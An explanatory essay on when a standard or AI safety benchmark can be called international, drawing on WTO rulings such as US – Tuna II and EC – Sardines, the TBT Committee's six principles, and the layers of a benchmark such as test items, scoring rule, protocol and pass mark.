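# What makes a standard international, and how its adoption by others is measured

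## What is being judged: standards, benchmarks and adoption

The term "international standard" usually means a document that an international body has approved for common and repeated use, such as a specification for freight containers or a format for telephone numbers. But people also call a document international because an international body recommends it, or because organisations in many countries use it. A document can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

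Suppose a university group writes 500 requests for help with serious crimes and publishes them as a safety benchmark, a test that scores AI models so that people can compare them. Five companies that develop AI models, four American and one European, include their scores in the reports that accompany their new models. If a journalist then calls the test an international standard, is that correct?

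The example may give the journalist a stronger case than real reporting would. Almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but reporting on safety and fairness lags well behind, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. AI News reported that most entries in the survey's table of safety and fairness benchmarks were empty. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Five developers reporting one safety test would therefore have stood out. Developers have since replaced both models.

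### Standards, technical regulations and benchmarks

Four organisations come up often in this subject. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together national standards bodies, whose experts draft standards in its technical committees. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for electrical and electronic technology. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, issues standards for telecommunication networks, called "Recommendations", and has more than 6,000 in force. The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees trade treaties, including the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), which sets out when governments should base their product rules on international standards.

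ISO/IEC Guide 21-1, *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The TBT Agreement, reproduced in the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, has nearly the same definition, but it treats every standard as voluntary and also covers documents approved without consensus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) also requires a recognised body and voluntary compliance, and it names ISO, IEC and ITU as the international standards bodies.

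All three definitions depend on approval. A specification or test can be used everywhere without approval from any international standardizing body, in which case it is usually called a de facto standard.

A technical regulation, by contrast, is compulsory. One of the WTO's examples is a legal limit on lead in the paint on toys. Rulings in WTO disputes have set three conditions for calling something a technical regulation: its requirements apply to an identifiable product or group of products, they specify at least one characteristic of the product, and compliance is mandatory. Governments often make a voluntary standard compulsory by writing it into a regulation. The binding force comes from the government, so it applies only where that government has authority. If one country required every chatbot on sale there to take the 500-request test, the test would be compulsory in that country,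 but its status elsewhere would not change.

Benchmarks come from a different tradition. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task or ability and that has been "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework". Under that definition, a dataset with a metric becomes a benchmark through use and needs no official approval. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) keeps most of the wording but requires less, since researchers only "typically" choose a benchmark as their common framework. A new test that nobody but its makers has run can therefore be a benchmark. That is closer to how developers use the word, and here "benchmark" means a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models.

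A standard gets its status from an act of approval, which a benchmark does not need. The two categories can still overlap. The European Union's regulation lists test methods among the things a technical specification may lay down, and a standards body could in principle approve the 500 requests and their scoring rule as a standard, although nobody has done so in the example.

### Two meanings of "adopted"

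The word "adopted" is more confusing than "standard" because standards bodies use it for two different acts. ISO/IEC's guide defines an international standard as one that an international standards organisation has "adopted" and made available to the public, meaning that the organisation has issued its own document. The guide also uses "adoption" for when a country or region publishes its own document based on an International Standard, or endorses the International Standard as equal in status to a national one, and identifies any deviations.

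Other official texts use "adoption" either for issuing a standard or for its later uptake by countries. In the European Union's regulation, a draft standard is a text "being considered for adoption" by the body that will issue it. The TBT Agreement likewise treats a standard as under preparation until the standardizing body has adopted it. ITU distinguishes the two acts. The ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2022) uses "approval" for the step by which ITU issues a Recommendation, while ITU describes Recommendations as non-mandatory "until they are adopted in national laws". In Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, the entry *taking over an international standard* (2013) prefers "taking over" for what countries do and adds that some people call this adoption.

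The rest of this discussion follows ITU's usage, which is the clearest. A standard is approved when the body that wrote it issues it. A standard or benchmark is adopted when someone other than its maker takes it up, whether a country, a regulator, a company or an evaluator. This meaning is broader than the one in Guide 21-1, which excludes the use of a standard in production, trade or legislation. It is broader so that it includes developers who run a safety test without publishing a national document. Electropedia recognises both the direct use of a standard in production or trade and its indirect use through another document that incorporates it.

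Guide 21-1 shows how mixing the two meanings of "adopted" can mislead. ISO and IEC issued the guide in May 2005 and confirmed it in October 2023, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC Guide 21-1:2005* (2005), the Serbian standards body's catalogue record. The Gulf states' standards body lists its own version as GSO (2017). The sentence "the guide has been adopted since 2005" is therefore true of ISO and IEC, but a reader who takes it to mean that the Gulf states have had their own version since 2005 is wrong by twelve years.

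A worse mistake is to count the approving body's members as adopters. ISO and IEC publish a guide once at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that cast a vote approve it, so a guide can appear even if a quarter of the voters opposed it and other members did not vote. Even a vote in favour does not put the guide into a national catalogue or a national law. The argument "ISO adopted it, and ISO has members all over the world, so countries all over the world have adopted it" uses "adopted" first to mean published and then to mean put to use, so its conclusion may be false even when its premises are true. Similarly, if a network of ten governments published the 500-request AI test, a journalist who wrote that ten governments had adopted it would be treating publication as use.

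### The layers of a benchmark

Suppose, then, that the journalist means adoption in the right sense, and that five developers really have taken up the test. It remains unclear what they have taken up. A benchmark result depends on four things:

- the test items, here the 500 requests;
- the scoring rule, which turns answers into a number. Say that an answer counts as a failure if it contains help that a criminal could use, and that the score is the percentage of requests that end in failure;
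- the evaluation protocol, the full procedure for running the test: which version of the items, what instructions surround each request, what settings the model runs on, how many attempts it gets, and who or what applies the scoring rule;
- the pass mark, the score at which somebody decides that the model is acceptable, say no more than 2 per cent failures.

A benchmark consists of a set of items and a scoring rule. Its makers may also set a protocol and a pass mark. Evaluators choose whichever of these the makers leave open.

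The choice of protocol can affect scores more than the differences between models do. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), which deals with benchmarks in another branch of AI, writes a score as $S(F; B, \Pi, T, C)$. Here $F$ is the method under test, $B$ is the benchmark, including its items and metric, $\Pi$ is the evaluation protocol, $T$ is the procedure for selecting and tuning the model, and $C$ is the resources the tester allows. Two published scores may share $B$ but differ in $\Pi$, $T$ and $C$, in which case they may not be comparable.

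The number of attempts allowed per request can greatly change a model's measured failure rate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each request one time in ten. With one attempt per request, its expected failure rate is 10 per cent. If another evaluator allows ten independent attempts and records a failure when any of them is harmful, the expected rate is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent, even though the model, the requests and the test for a harmful answer are the same. Two developers could publish these figures under the same benchmark's name, and a reader would conclude that one model was far more dangerous than the other.

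The number of attempts is only one of several settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to record how much reasoning effort the model used, which company's servers it ran on, and whether its safeguards were on. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises that scoring should always be comparable, but that how uniform prompts and settings should be depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to find prompts that suit that model, and those prompts may work badly for another.

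Each layer can be adopted without the others. The Network's guidance, for example, deals mainly with the protocol and leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results. Every evaluator in the world could follow it and still have no test items in common. Common practice is new even for protocols. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its own voluntary guidance for comment in January 2026, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

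Test items can also spread without a scoring rule. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) describes two benchmarks built on one dataset. The first requires a minimum accuracy and then measures how fast the hardware runs, while the other looks only for the most accurate algorithm. One laboratory may therefore use the dataset to measure speed and another to measure accuracy. By contrast, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that gives participants common metrics and scoring but hides the test items from developers. Hiding the items makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but it also means that an outside laboratory could copy the method without being able to run the same test.

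The pass mark is the layer that people most often wrongly assume is present. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 per cent) rely mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. But "pass" here describes a single answer. A model that fails on 3 per cent of requests scores 3 per cent, and the scoring rule does not specify how high a score is too high. Safety engineers in other industries decide this separately, by setting a target for the acceptable probability of dangerous failure.

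A pass mark is hard to standardise because the same score can stand for different amounts of risk. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share it did not refuse by how often such requests appear in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Per 100,000 queries, this gave roughly 1 unrefused request about self-harm and 7 involving hate or toxicity. A pass mark of 95 per cent refusals would accept the model in both categories, although hate or toxicity requests get through several times as often. Two governments could agree on the items, the scoring rule and the protocol, and still set different pass marks because they tolerate different risks.

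The first task is to identify which layer someone claims is international. In the example, the journalist has evidence about the items and perhaps the scoring rule. If the five developers each chose their own number of attempts, they share no common protocol. Nobody has proposed a pass mark.

### Three grounds for the label, and the order of the checks

Once the layer is clear, someone might call it international on three grounds. The first is approval, which means that an international body issued the document under its own procedures. The evidence is the document itself, the body's record of the decision, and proof that the body counts as international, which in WTO law depends on who may join. The second is recommendation, which means that an international body advises others to use a document, which it may not have written. The evidence is the text of the advice and the list of those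 it addresses. The third is actual use by many countries or organisations, which only a count of users can establish.

ITU's approval of a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. ITU reports that networks generally do comply, because the standards are of high quality and because networks that follow them can connect with one another. This claim about use comes from the organization that makes the standards, so it would need independent figures before it could support the label "international" on its own. ITU calls an approved standard a "Recommendation", so a document with that title has been approved, whether or not ITU has also given advice about using it.

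The 500-request test is used to some extent, but it has been neither approved nor recommended. People disagree about whether use alone can ever be enough, and whether it counts for more or less than a recommendation.

The checks go in this order:

1. Identify the document or test, its version, and the layer in question.
2. Find out which body approved it, if any did, and whether that body is international.
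3. Examine how the body made it: who could take part, and how it reached its decision.
4. Decide what a recommendation can prove and what use can prove.
5. Measure adoption, through national catalogues and laws in the case of a standard, and through developers' and evaluators' published reports in the case of a benchmark.

Counting comes last because the unit being counted has to be defined first. Someone who starts by counting the five developers' reports will get five, without knowing whether that means five runs of one test or five different tests with the same name.

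## Checking the body that approved the document

After identifying the document being called international, the next step is to find out which body approved it and whether that body is itself international. Any association can put "international" in its name, so the name is not evidence. The most developed test comes from WTO law, where governments have argued the question in disputes over tuna and sardines because the answer affects which product rules a country may keep. Whether the WTO's TBT Agreement covers AI models is unsettled, but the test is useful outside the treaty too, because it replaces a vague word with questions that a reader can answer from a body's statutes and records.

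### What depends on the answer

Under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, a WTO member that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard, or its relevant parts, as a basis for the regulation if that standard exists or is about to be completed. The member is exempt if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate or geography. Members also have an incentive to follow international standards, because under Article 2.5 WTO judges presume that a regulation in accordance with a relevant one does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A complaining country can still overturn this presumption with evidence.

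Suppose a country drafts its own rule for the plugs on electric kettles. It can design the rule as it likes, within the agreement's general limits on discrimination and needless trade barriers, unless there is an international standard. In that case it has to start from the standard, or the government of a country that exports kettles can bring a case. In the WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), a ruling on palm oil, the panel said such a government would have to show three things: that a relevant international standard exists or is imminent, that the regulation does not use it as a basis, and that the standard is not an ineffective or inappropriate means to the regulator's ends.

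The duty also applies to regulations older than the standard. The palm oil panel agreed with an earlier panel that members have an ongoing obligation to reassess their rules when a standard appears or changes. A committee's voluntary document can therefore create pressure to change a law that a parliament passed years before. Much of the test makes sense as a way to reserve such power for documents that every WTO member had a chance to help write.

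### The definition in *US – Tuna II*

In WTO disputes, a panel hears the case first, and the Appellate Body hears appeals on points of law. The Appellate Body worked out its test in 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States known as *US – Tuna II*. Mexico objected to American law's conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe". It argued, among other things, that the United States should have based those conditions on an existing standard under the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), a treaty that covers tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific.

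The AIDCP had a definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna and a system for tracking and certifying the fish. Like the American label, these covered which fishing methods are compatible with the words "dolphin-safe" on a tin. The two governments disagreed about whether "the AIDCP standard" meant only the definition or also the certification system. Benchmarks present the same difficulty over which layers a name covers. The panel had accepted the standard as a relevant international standard, and the United States appealed.

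The Appellate Body's first problem was that the TBT Agreement does not define "international standard". It defines a "standard" and, separately, an "international body or system", whose membership must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. For other terms, it refers to the 1991 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary of standardization. Where the two differ, the agreement's own definitions prevail.

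Guide 2, in nearly the same words as Guide 21-1, defines an international standard as one that an international organisation approves and publishes. From this, the Appellate Body inferred that a standard's international character depends primarily on the body that approves it. The subject matter does not appear to count. The fact that dolphins and tuna cross borders could not make the AIDCP's definition international. By the same reasoning, a test of whether AI models help with serious crimes is not international just because crime is a worldwide problem.

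The Appellate Body held that the approving entity only has to be a "body", and that the panel had been wrong to look for an "organization". Guide 2 refers to an "organization", which has members, a constitution and its own administration. The TBT Agreement, whose wording prevails, uses the wider word "body", which Guide 2 defines as a legal or administrative entity with specific tasks and composition. A committee set up under a treaty could therefore qualify in principle, even if it has no administration of its own.

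The Appellate Body held that an international standard needs the approval of an international standardizing body. Such a body has recognised activities in standardization, and its membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. Panels should read the parts of this definition together. The Appellate Body left open whether a standard must meet further procedural conditions, such as consensus or publication, because the United States' appeal concerned only the approving body.

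### Recognised activities

To "recognise" a standards body can mean to acknowledge that it exists or to accept it as valid, and the Appellate Body kept both senses. For the first, WTO members must at least know, or have reason to expect, that the standards body is working on standards. A group that drafts in private and then publishes a finished text would struggle to meet this condition. The second is easier to show when the standards body follows the six principles for making international standards that the WTO's TBT Committee issued in 2000, including transparency and openness.

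The panel had treated the participation of countries in the AIDCP as evidence that they recognised its activities. The United States objected that this made the requirement meaningless, because every standard would meet it if countries recognised a standard simply by writing it. The WTO Appellate Body partly accepted this objection. It said that participation is evidence of recognition, and stronger evidence when more countries take part, but is not necessarily enough, because an international standard creates obligations for all WTO members, including those that had no part in developing it. Evidence of recognition can come from both WTO members and national standardizing bodies.

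In other respects the requirement is fairly easy to meet. Standardization need not be the body's main function. The Appellate Body also thought that a body with a single standard could qualify if, for example, many WTO members had helped to develop it. It disagreed with the United States, which argued that the plural "activities" implied more than one standard, and that requiring more than one would let countries know in advance which bodies could create obligations for them.

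A body can qualify before its standards are widely used. Acknowledgment of its standards by WTO members and national bodies is highly pertinent evidence of recognition, but the Appellate Body declined to make wide use a condition. Under the WTO test, a new standard can therefore be international before anyone has adopted it. The definition does require approval by an international standardizing body, so heavy use cannot make up for the lack of that approval.

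### Open membership, and why the dolphin-safe standard failed

The tuna case depended on whether the body that approved the standard was open. The Appellate Body held that an open body is one whose membership is not restricted, so a body does not qualify if only some WTO members' bodies are eligible to join from the start. Regional bodies therefore do not meet the definition, however many countries they include.

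The openness condition concerns who may join, regardless of who has joined. For example, a standards body with 40 member countries is open if it admits the national body of any WTO member that applies. A body with 100 member countries that admits newcomers only when all existing members agree is not open unless it can show that their agreement is automatic.

The Appellate Body took two further conditions from the TBT Committee's principles. The body that approves a standard must be open at every stage of the standard's development, so it cannot admit others only after the text is written. It must also be open without discrimination, both in its rules and in practice. A body might fail this condition if it charges a joining fee that poorer countries' standards bodies cannot afford, even if the fee is the same for everyone.

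Ten years earlier, the panel in a dispute over sardines had called the principles a policy statement of preference that did not control the meaning of the treaty. The Appellate Body now held that they could be considered a "subsequent agreement", which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows judges to use when they interpret a treaty. It reasoned that the committee includes every WTO member, that it reached the decision by consensus after the TBT Agreement was concluded, and that the decision was meant to clarify what an international standard is. The weight given to the principles depends on how specifically they bear on the words in dispute, and they bore directly on "open" and "recognized activities".

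During the signature period, states whose vessels fished for tuna in the area could sign the AIDCP. Later, any other state or regional economic organisation needed an invitation, which the existing parties decided on by consensus. Mexico called the invitation a "formality" and added that no other country had expressed an interest in joining. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that an invitation can be a formality, but only if it follows automatically once a country has expressed interest, and Mexico had not proved this. The United States had pointed out at the hearing that Mexico itself had met difficulties in joining the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission.

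Mexico said the AIDCP had never turned anyone away. That gives its argument some force, but a lack of refusals is weak evidence of openness, because countries that expect a refusal may not apply and a consensus rule lets any one party keep a newcomer out. The Appellate Body concluded that the AIDCP was not open to all WTO members, so it was not an international standardizing body and its standard was not an international standard. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the AIDCP had recognised activities or was a "body".

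This part of the ruling did not depend on how well the definition protected dolphins, and it did not change the outcome under Article 2.4. The panel had already rejected Mexico's claim under that article because Mexico had not shown that the AIDCP standard was an effective and appropriate means of achieving the American objectives. The United States lost the case under a different provision, on discrimination.

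### Sardines and the question of consensus

A European regulation of 1989 reserved the trade name "preserved sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exports a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*, which could not be sold in Europe as any kind of sardine. Peru challenged the regulation in a case known as *EC – Sardines*. It relied on a standard for canned sardines, Codex Stan 94, from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body of the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization (WHO). The standard dates from 1978 and covers 21 species. It reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus* but allows the other species to be sold as "X sardines", where X is a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name. It therefore allowed the label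 "Peruvian sardines", which the European regulation prohibited.

In *European Communities* (2002), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected an argument by the European Communities, as the European Union was then called in trade matters, that a standard counts as international only if the standardizing body approved it by consensus. An explanatory note in the TBT Agreement states that the international standardization community bases its standards on consensus, but the Appellate Body pointed to the note's next sentence, which extends the Agreement to documents not based on consensus. It concluded that the negotiators had deliberately left consensus out of the treaty's definition, since Guide 2 includes it.

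The holding applies only to the TBT Agreement, and a standards body can still require consensus under its own rules. It also made little difference in this case, because the panel had found no evidence in the record that the Codex Commission had approved the standard without consensus.

The rule that an international standard need not be based on consensus is less secure than it was in 2002. In *US – Tuna II* the Appellate Body said it did not need to decide the question, as if it were still open. The same ruling gave new legal weight to the TBT Committee's principles, which include consensus. A government that wanted to resist a standard could now argue that the principles restore the consensus requirement that the treaty's definition leaves out. Under the existing rulings, a lack of consensus does not disqualify a standard, but anyone checking a document should record how the body reached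 its decision.

The European Communities also argued that it had used Codex Stan 94 as a basis for its regulation, because it had followed the part that reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*. It claimed that a "rational relationship" between the standard and the regulation was enough, but the WTO Appellate Body required a much closer one. At a minimum, a regulation cannot contradict the standard it is based on, and a regulator cannot select some of the relevant parts and ignore the rest. The European rule prohibited a name that the standard allowed, so the European Communities lost. A government or company can easily make the same mistake with any long document by following one convenient clause and then reporting that it follows the standard.

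### Lists of named bodies

Another WTO treaty, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), avoids most of this argument by naming the bodies. It defines international standards as those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food safety, the International Office of Epizootics (now the World Organisation for Animal Health) for animal health, and the organisations working under the International Plant Protection Convention for plant health. A committee of all WTO members can add other organisations that are open to every member. The WTO Appellate Body noted in its tuna ruling that the committee had not yet added any.

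Checking the approving body is much quicker when the rules list the bodies that qualify. The SPS Agreement lists the Codex Commission, so a dispute under it about a Codex limit on pesticide residues does not require anyone to examine who may join the Commission. The same Commission approved Codex Stan 94, but that standard had to meet the general definition because the name of a tinned fish falls under the TBT Agreement, which has no such list. The European Union's regulation on standardisation also uses a list.

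The disadvantage is that a list favours bodies that already exist. The TBT Agreement has no list, which the Appellate Body took as a sign that the agreement is also meant to encourage standards from bodies that were not yet active when governments signed it. It weighed this aim against the need for wide participation and transparency, which is greater when standards have more legal effect. The difference could be large for a new technology. A body founded last year could produce an international standard under the TBT Agreement if it met the conditions, but under a list it would have to wait to be added.

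### When the document fails for other reasons

Two later disputes raised other problems. In the first, the government defending its regulation wanted the guidelines it had followed to count as an international standard. Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia challenged Australia's law requiring plain packaging for tobacco. Australia invoked the presumption in Article 2.5, arguing that its law followed guidelines that recommend plain packaging and were made under the WHO's tobacco control treaty. *Australia's tobacco plain packaging not WTO-illegal, says WTO* (Raja, 2018) quotes the panel's remark that 180 countries had adopted the treaty.

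The panel found in 2018 that Australia had not shown the guidelines to be a "standard" at all. *The FCTC and its Role in WTO Law* (Gruszczynski and Melillo, 2018) lists the four conditions the panel used, all from the TBT Agreement's definition of a standard. According to Zhou (2019), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in the WTO Panel's decision*, the guidelines failed the condition that a standard be for common and repeated use. Their purpose, given in the opening paragraph of the WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 11*, was to help countries carry out a binding treaty obligation, and the panel did not think they were intended to create order across the WTO's membership.

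This is a narrow reading of "common and repeated use". Guidelines that treaty parties can consult every time they revise their rules on cigarette packs would seem to qualify in the ordinary sense of the words. Although the guidelines failed the definition, the panel still relied on them as evidence, for example that packaging is a form of promotion. Australia won without the presumption, and the WTO's *Australia*, a one-page summary of the case, records that the Appellate Body upheld the main conclusions in 2020.

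In the palm oil dispute, Malaysia objected that European Union rules contradicted four ISO standards on environmental assessment and bioenergy. The rules limited how far biofuel from certain crops could count towards the EU's renewable energy targets. Both sides accepted ISO's standing and agreed that these were international standards, and the WTO panel, which cited the definition from *US – Tuna II*, saw no reason to disagree. Malaysia lost this claim because the standards were not "relevant".

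The European rules dealt with indirect land-use change. When farmers switch a field from food to fuel crops, someone elsewhere may clear a forest to grow the missing food, and the clearing releases greenhouse gases. The ISO standards left such effects out of their methods, but a note in one of them recommends that carbon footprint studies include indirect land-use change once an internationally agreed procedure exists. Malaysia read this as prohibiting its inclusion until then. The panel disagreed, partly because ISO's drafting rules don't allow notes to set requirements, and partly because another clause in the same standard explains how to report these emissions if someone calculates them.

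The WTO panel treated a standard as relevant only if it addressed the challenged requirement itself. It was not enough for the standard and the regulation to both concern biofuel, or even biofuel's effect on the climate. Similarly, an ISO standard for testing whether chatbots refuse criminal requests would not be relevant to a rule about chatbots leaking personal data, although both concern chatbot safety. The panel did find against the European Union on other claims, including its failure to notify other members of the proposed limits.

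### A checklist

Because a document has to meet every condition, a check can stop at the first clear failure, as the Appellate Body did with the AIDCP. Starting with the rules on joining often saves time, because they usually fill only a clause or two in a founding document, while the evidence of recognition is scattered and a matter of degree. The university group behind the 500-request test would fail on the joining rules if only its own researchers can be members. For a network of ten governments, the checker needs to find out how another government could join.

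| Question | Evidence to collect | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document a standard? | Its statement of purpose and scope; whether compliance is voluntary | It only helps the parties to one treaty carry out a binding obligation |
| Did a body approve it? | The record of the decision; the statute or terms of reference that give the body its tasks and composition | The document has authors or a publisher, but no decision by a body |
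| Do others recognise the body's work on standards? | Public notices of work in progress; lists of countries that took part; references by governments and national standards bodies | Only the people who wrote the document acknowledge it, or WTO members had no reason to know of the work |
| Who may join? | The accession clause; the record of applications, including refusals | Membership is regional or restricted to founders, or existing members can refuse an applicant |
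| Was the body open at every stage, and on equal terms? | The dates when membership opened and drafting began; fees; rights to take part in drafting and policy | The body opened only after it had finished the text, or some countries face harder terms |
| Does the standard address the matter in hand? | The clauses on the exact requirement at issue, read together with the exclusions | It covers the same product but leaves that requirement out |

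## Checking how the document was made

A body that every country may join can still make a particular document badly. It might give outsiders a week to comment on 200 pages, or approve a text over the objections of every member from one continent. The next step is therefore to check how the document was made. The usual criteria are the six principles that the WTO's TBT Committee issued in 2000: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and the development dimension. The WTO Appellate Body later recalled that the committee, in its review that year, had warned that standards might harm trade if they came from bodies with no procedure for hearing a wide range of interests.

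*International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013), a paper by two WTO staff members, summarises the decision. The decision is worded broadly. For example, it calls for "adequate" time for comments without giving a minimum number of days. A checker has to find the records and then judge whether they show enough to meet it.

### The six principles

Transparency is the easiest principle to check from outside. A standards body should make the essential information about its work programme, proposals and final results easily accessible to interested parties in at least all WTO members, and give them time to comment in writing. A reviewer can look for a dated work programme that listed the document early, a public draft, the opening and closing dates of the comment period, and the comments with the drafters' replies.

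The European Union's regulation on standardisation requires detailed records. European and national standards bodies must publish a work programme at least once a year, listing each planned standard's subject, the stage it has reached and any international standard it is based on. They must also reply within three months to comments from one another or from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A standards body breaches transparency most clearly when nothing about a document is public before the finished text.

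Openness overlaps with the earlier check on membership, but it also requires that members can take part without discrimination when the body sets policy and at every stage of drafting. To check this, the checker needs attendance lists and the rules on who may propose new work, as well as the membership list. The EU regulation separates the proposal of new work, the technical discussion, the comments on drafts and the later revision, and a checker can ask who took part in each. A body that lets any country join but keeps the technical discussion for a working group of its founders breaches the principle.

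Under the principle of impartiality and consensus, the process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions. In the tuna dispute, the United States complained that the dolphin agreement's rules on joining left out countries with an interest in consumers or conservation. The Appellate Body agreed that a standards body must not privilege particular interests. The United States made a similar complaint about the International Olive Council, saying that its olive oil grading standard reflected input only from European and Mediterranean countries.

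The body should also have consensus procedures that try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, though unanimity is not required. The ballot result helps in checking this, especially when broken down by country, but the checker also needs minutes showing how the drafters handled objections. There may be a breach even with 95 per cent in favour if the chair refused to discuss the other 5 per cent's reasons. A vote of 80 per cent after three rounds of revision may be acceptable.

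Governments sometimes cite such flaws to defend their own rules. China, Japan, Korea and the European Union objected that American packaging rules for lithium batteries on aircraft went beyond the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The United States replied that ICAO had not considered all the relevant science. ICAO was also criticized for deciding by vote rather than by consensus. The United States had an interest in finding fault with ICAO's process, so its complaint is a reason to check ICAO's records but does not establish a breach.

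Effectiveness and relevance depend more on a document's content than on its procedure. A standard should respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific developments in various countries. It should not distort the global market, hold back innovation or favour one region's characteristics when other regions have different needs. Where possible, it should specify performance instead of design. For example, it could require a fire door to hold back flames for 30 minutes instead of requiring five centimetres of oak, which would favour countries with oak forests. Useful records include the evidence the drafters consulted, the date of the next review and the outcome of the last one, such as ISO and IEC's confirmation of Guide 21-1 in 2023. A breach might be a twenty-year-old standard that nobody has reviewed, or one that assumes every country has the same electrical supply.

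Coherence means that standards bodies should avoid duplicating one another's work and cooperate to prevent conflicting standards. Evidence of this includes agreements between bodies, joint meetings and the document's own list of related standards. A dispute over the word "fresh" shows what can go wrong. Brazil and Australia objected to a European rule that kept previously frozen poultry out of "fresh" poultry preparations, and they cited definitions from bodies including the World Organisation for Animal Health. Wijkström and McDaniels point out that the European rule seems to match a definition from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body in the sardines case. When two bodies define a word differently, governments on each side of a dispute can cite an international standard, so they have little reason to change their laws.

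The development dimension concerns countries that are free to take part but cannot afford to. Standards bodies should not exclude developing countries in practice, and should look for tangible ways to help them participate, which may include technical assistance. Travel grants, lower fees and translated drafts show that a body has tried to help, but the number of delegates from developing countries who attended and commented is better evidence. The EU regulation similarly requires national standards bodies to make access easier for small firms, for instance through free drafts, special rates, or a way to take part without becoming members.

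Few documents will do well on all six principles. Wijkström and McDaniels doubt that a standards body can be fully open, impartial and attentive to developing countries while also delivering the best technical content. They ask whether consensus among everyone would weaken standards, slow the work and drive it into private, national or regional groups. A checker who required every principle to be fully met would probably accept no document as an international standard, so it is more useful to ask which principles a document falls short on and how badly.

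### What legal weight the principles have

The principles had little legal force at first and, according to Wijkström and McDaniels, went "relatively unnoticed" for a decade. The sardines panel had called them a policy statement, but in 2012 the Appellate Body treated them as a subsequent agreement, which gave them more legal weight.

In the tuna case, the Appellate Body used the six principles as a guide to the meaning of "open" and "recognized activities". It did not make all six of them conditions, although Japan had argued that no document should count as an international standard if its makers had disregarded them. Apart from openness, following the principles is only evidence of recognition. A standards body that duplicates another's work therefore has a weaker claim to recognition, but the ruling does not disqualify it for that reason. The Appellate Body left room for later cases to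 use other parts of the decision that sets out the principles.

Some trade agreements make the principles the test for whether an international standard exists, not just an aid to interpreting that test. According to the Trade Compliance Center's *What are International Standards?*, an undated page from the US Commerce Department, the United States and its then recent free trade partners agreed to apply the principles in this way. Negotiators elsewhere have also drawn on them. In *How does the regular work of WTO influence regional trade agreements?*, McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018) examined 260 regional agreements to see how far they had taken up the principles. The same document could therefore have a different status under two treaties that bind the same country.

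### The dispute over names and process

Governments disagree about whether a standard is international because of the process used to write it or because of the body that wrote it. The United States takes the first view. Weiss (2016), in remarks from 2011 that set out US trade policy, argued that under the TBT Committee's decision, the process is critical and the name of the body is irrelevant. ASTM International, the American standards body that published the remarks, has an interest in this view because official lists of international bodies tend to omit ASTM.

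The European Union's regulation identifies international standards by a list of bodies. Article 2(1)(a) defines an international standard as one "adopted by an international standardisation body", and Article 2(9) limits that term to ISO, IEC and ITU. The definition sets no condition on how those bodies work, so an ASTM standard is not international under the regulation, however open the process was.

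The definition's limit to three international bodies applies only "for the purposes of this Regulation", and the EU has accepted others elsewhere. In the sardines dispute, it did not contest that the Codex Commission was an international standardizing body. In a disagreement over olive oil, it accused the United States of departing from Codex standards.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the regulation, as Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The new system would keep most of the current structure but let the Commission send some requests to organisations other than the three recognised European ones, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that outside organisations could contribute where a need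 is urgent or highly specialised. These changes concern how European standards are made. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal, so the 2012 definition applies for now.

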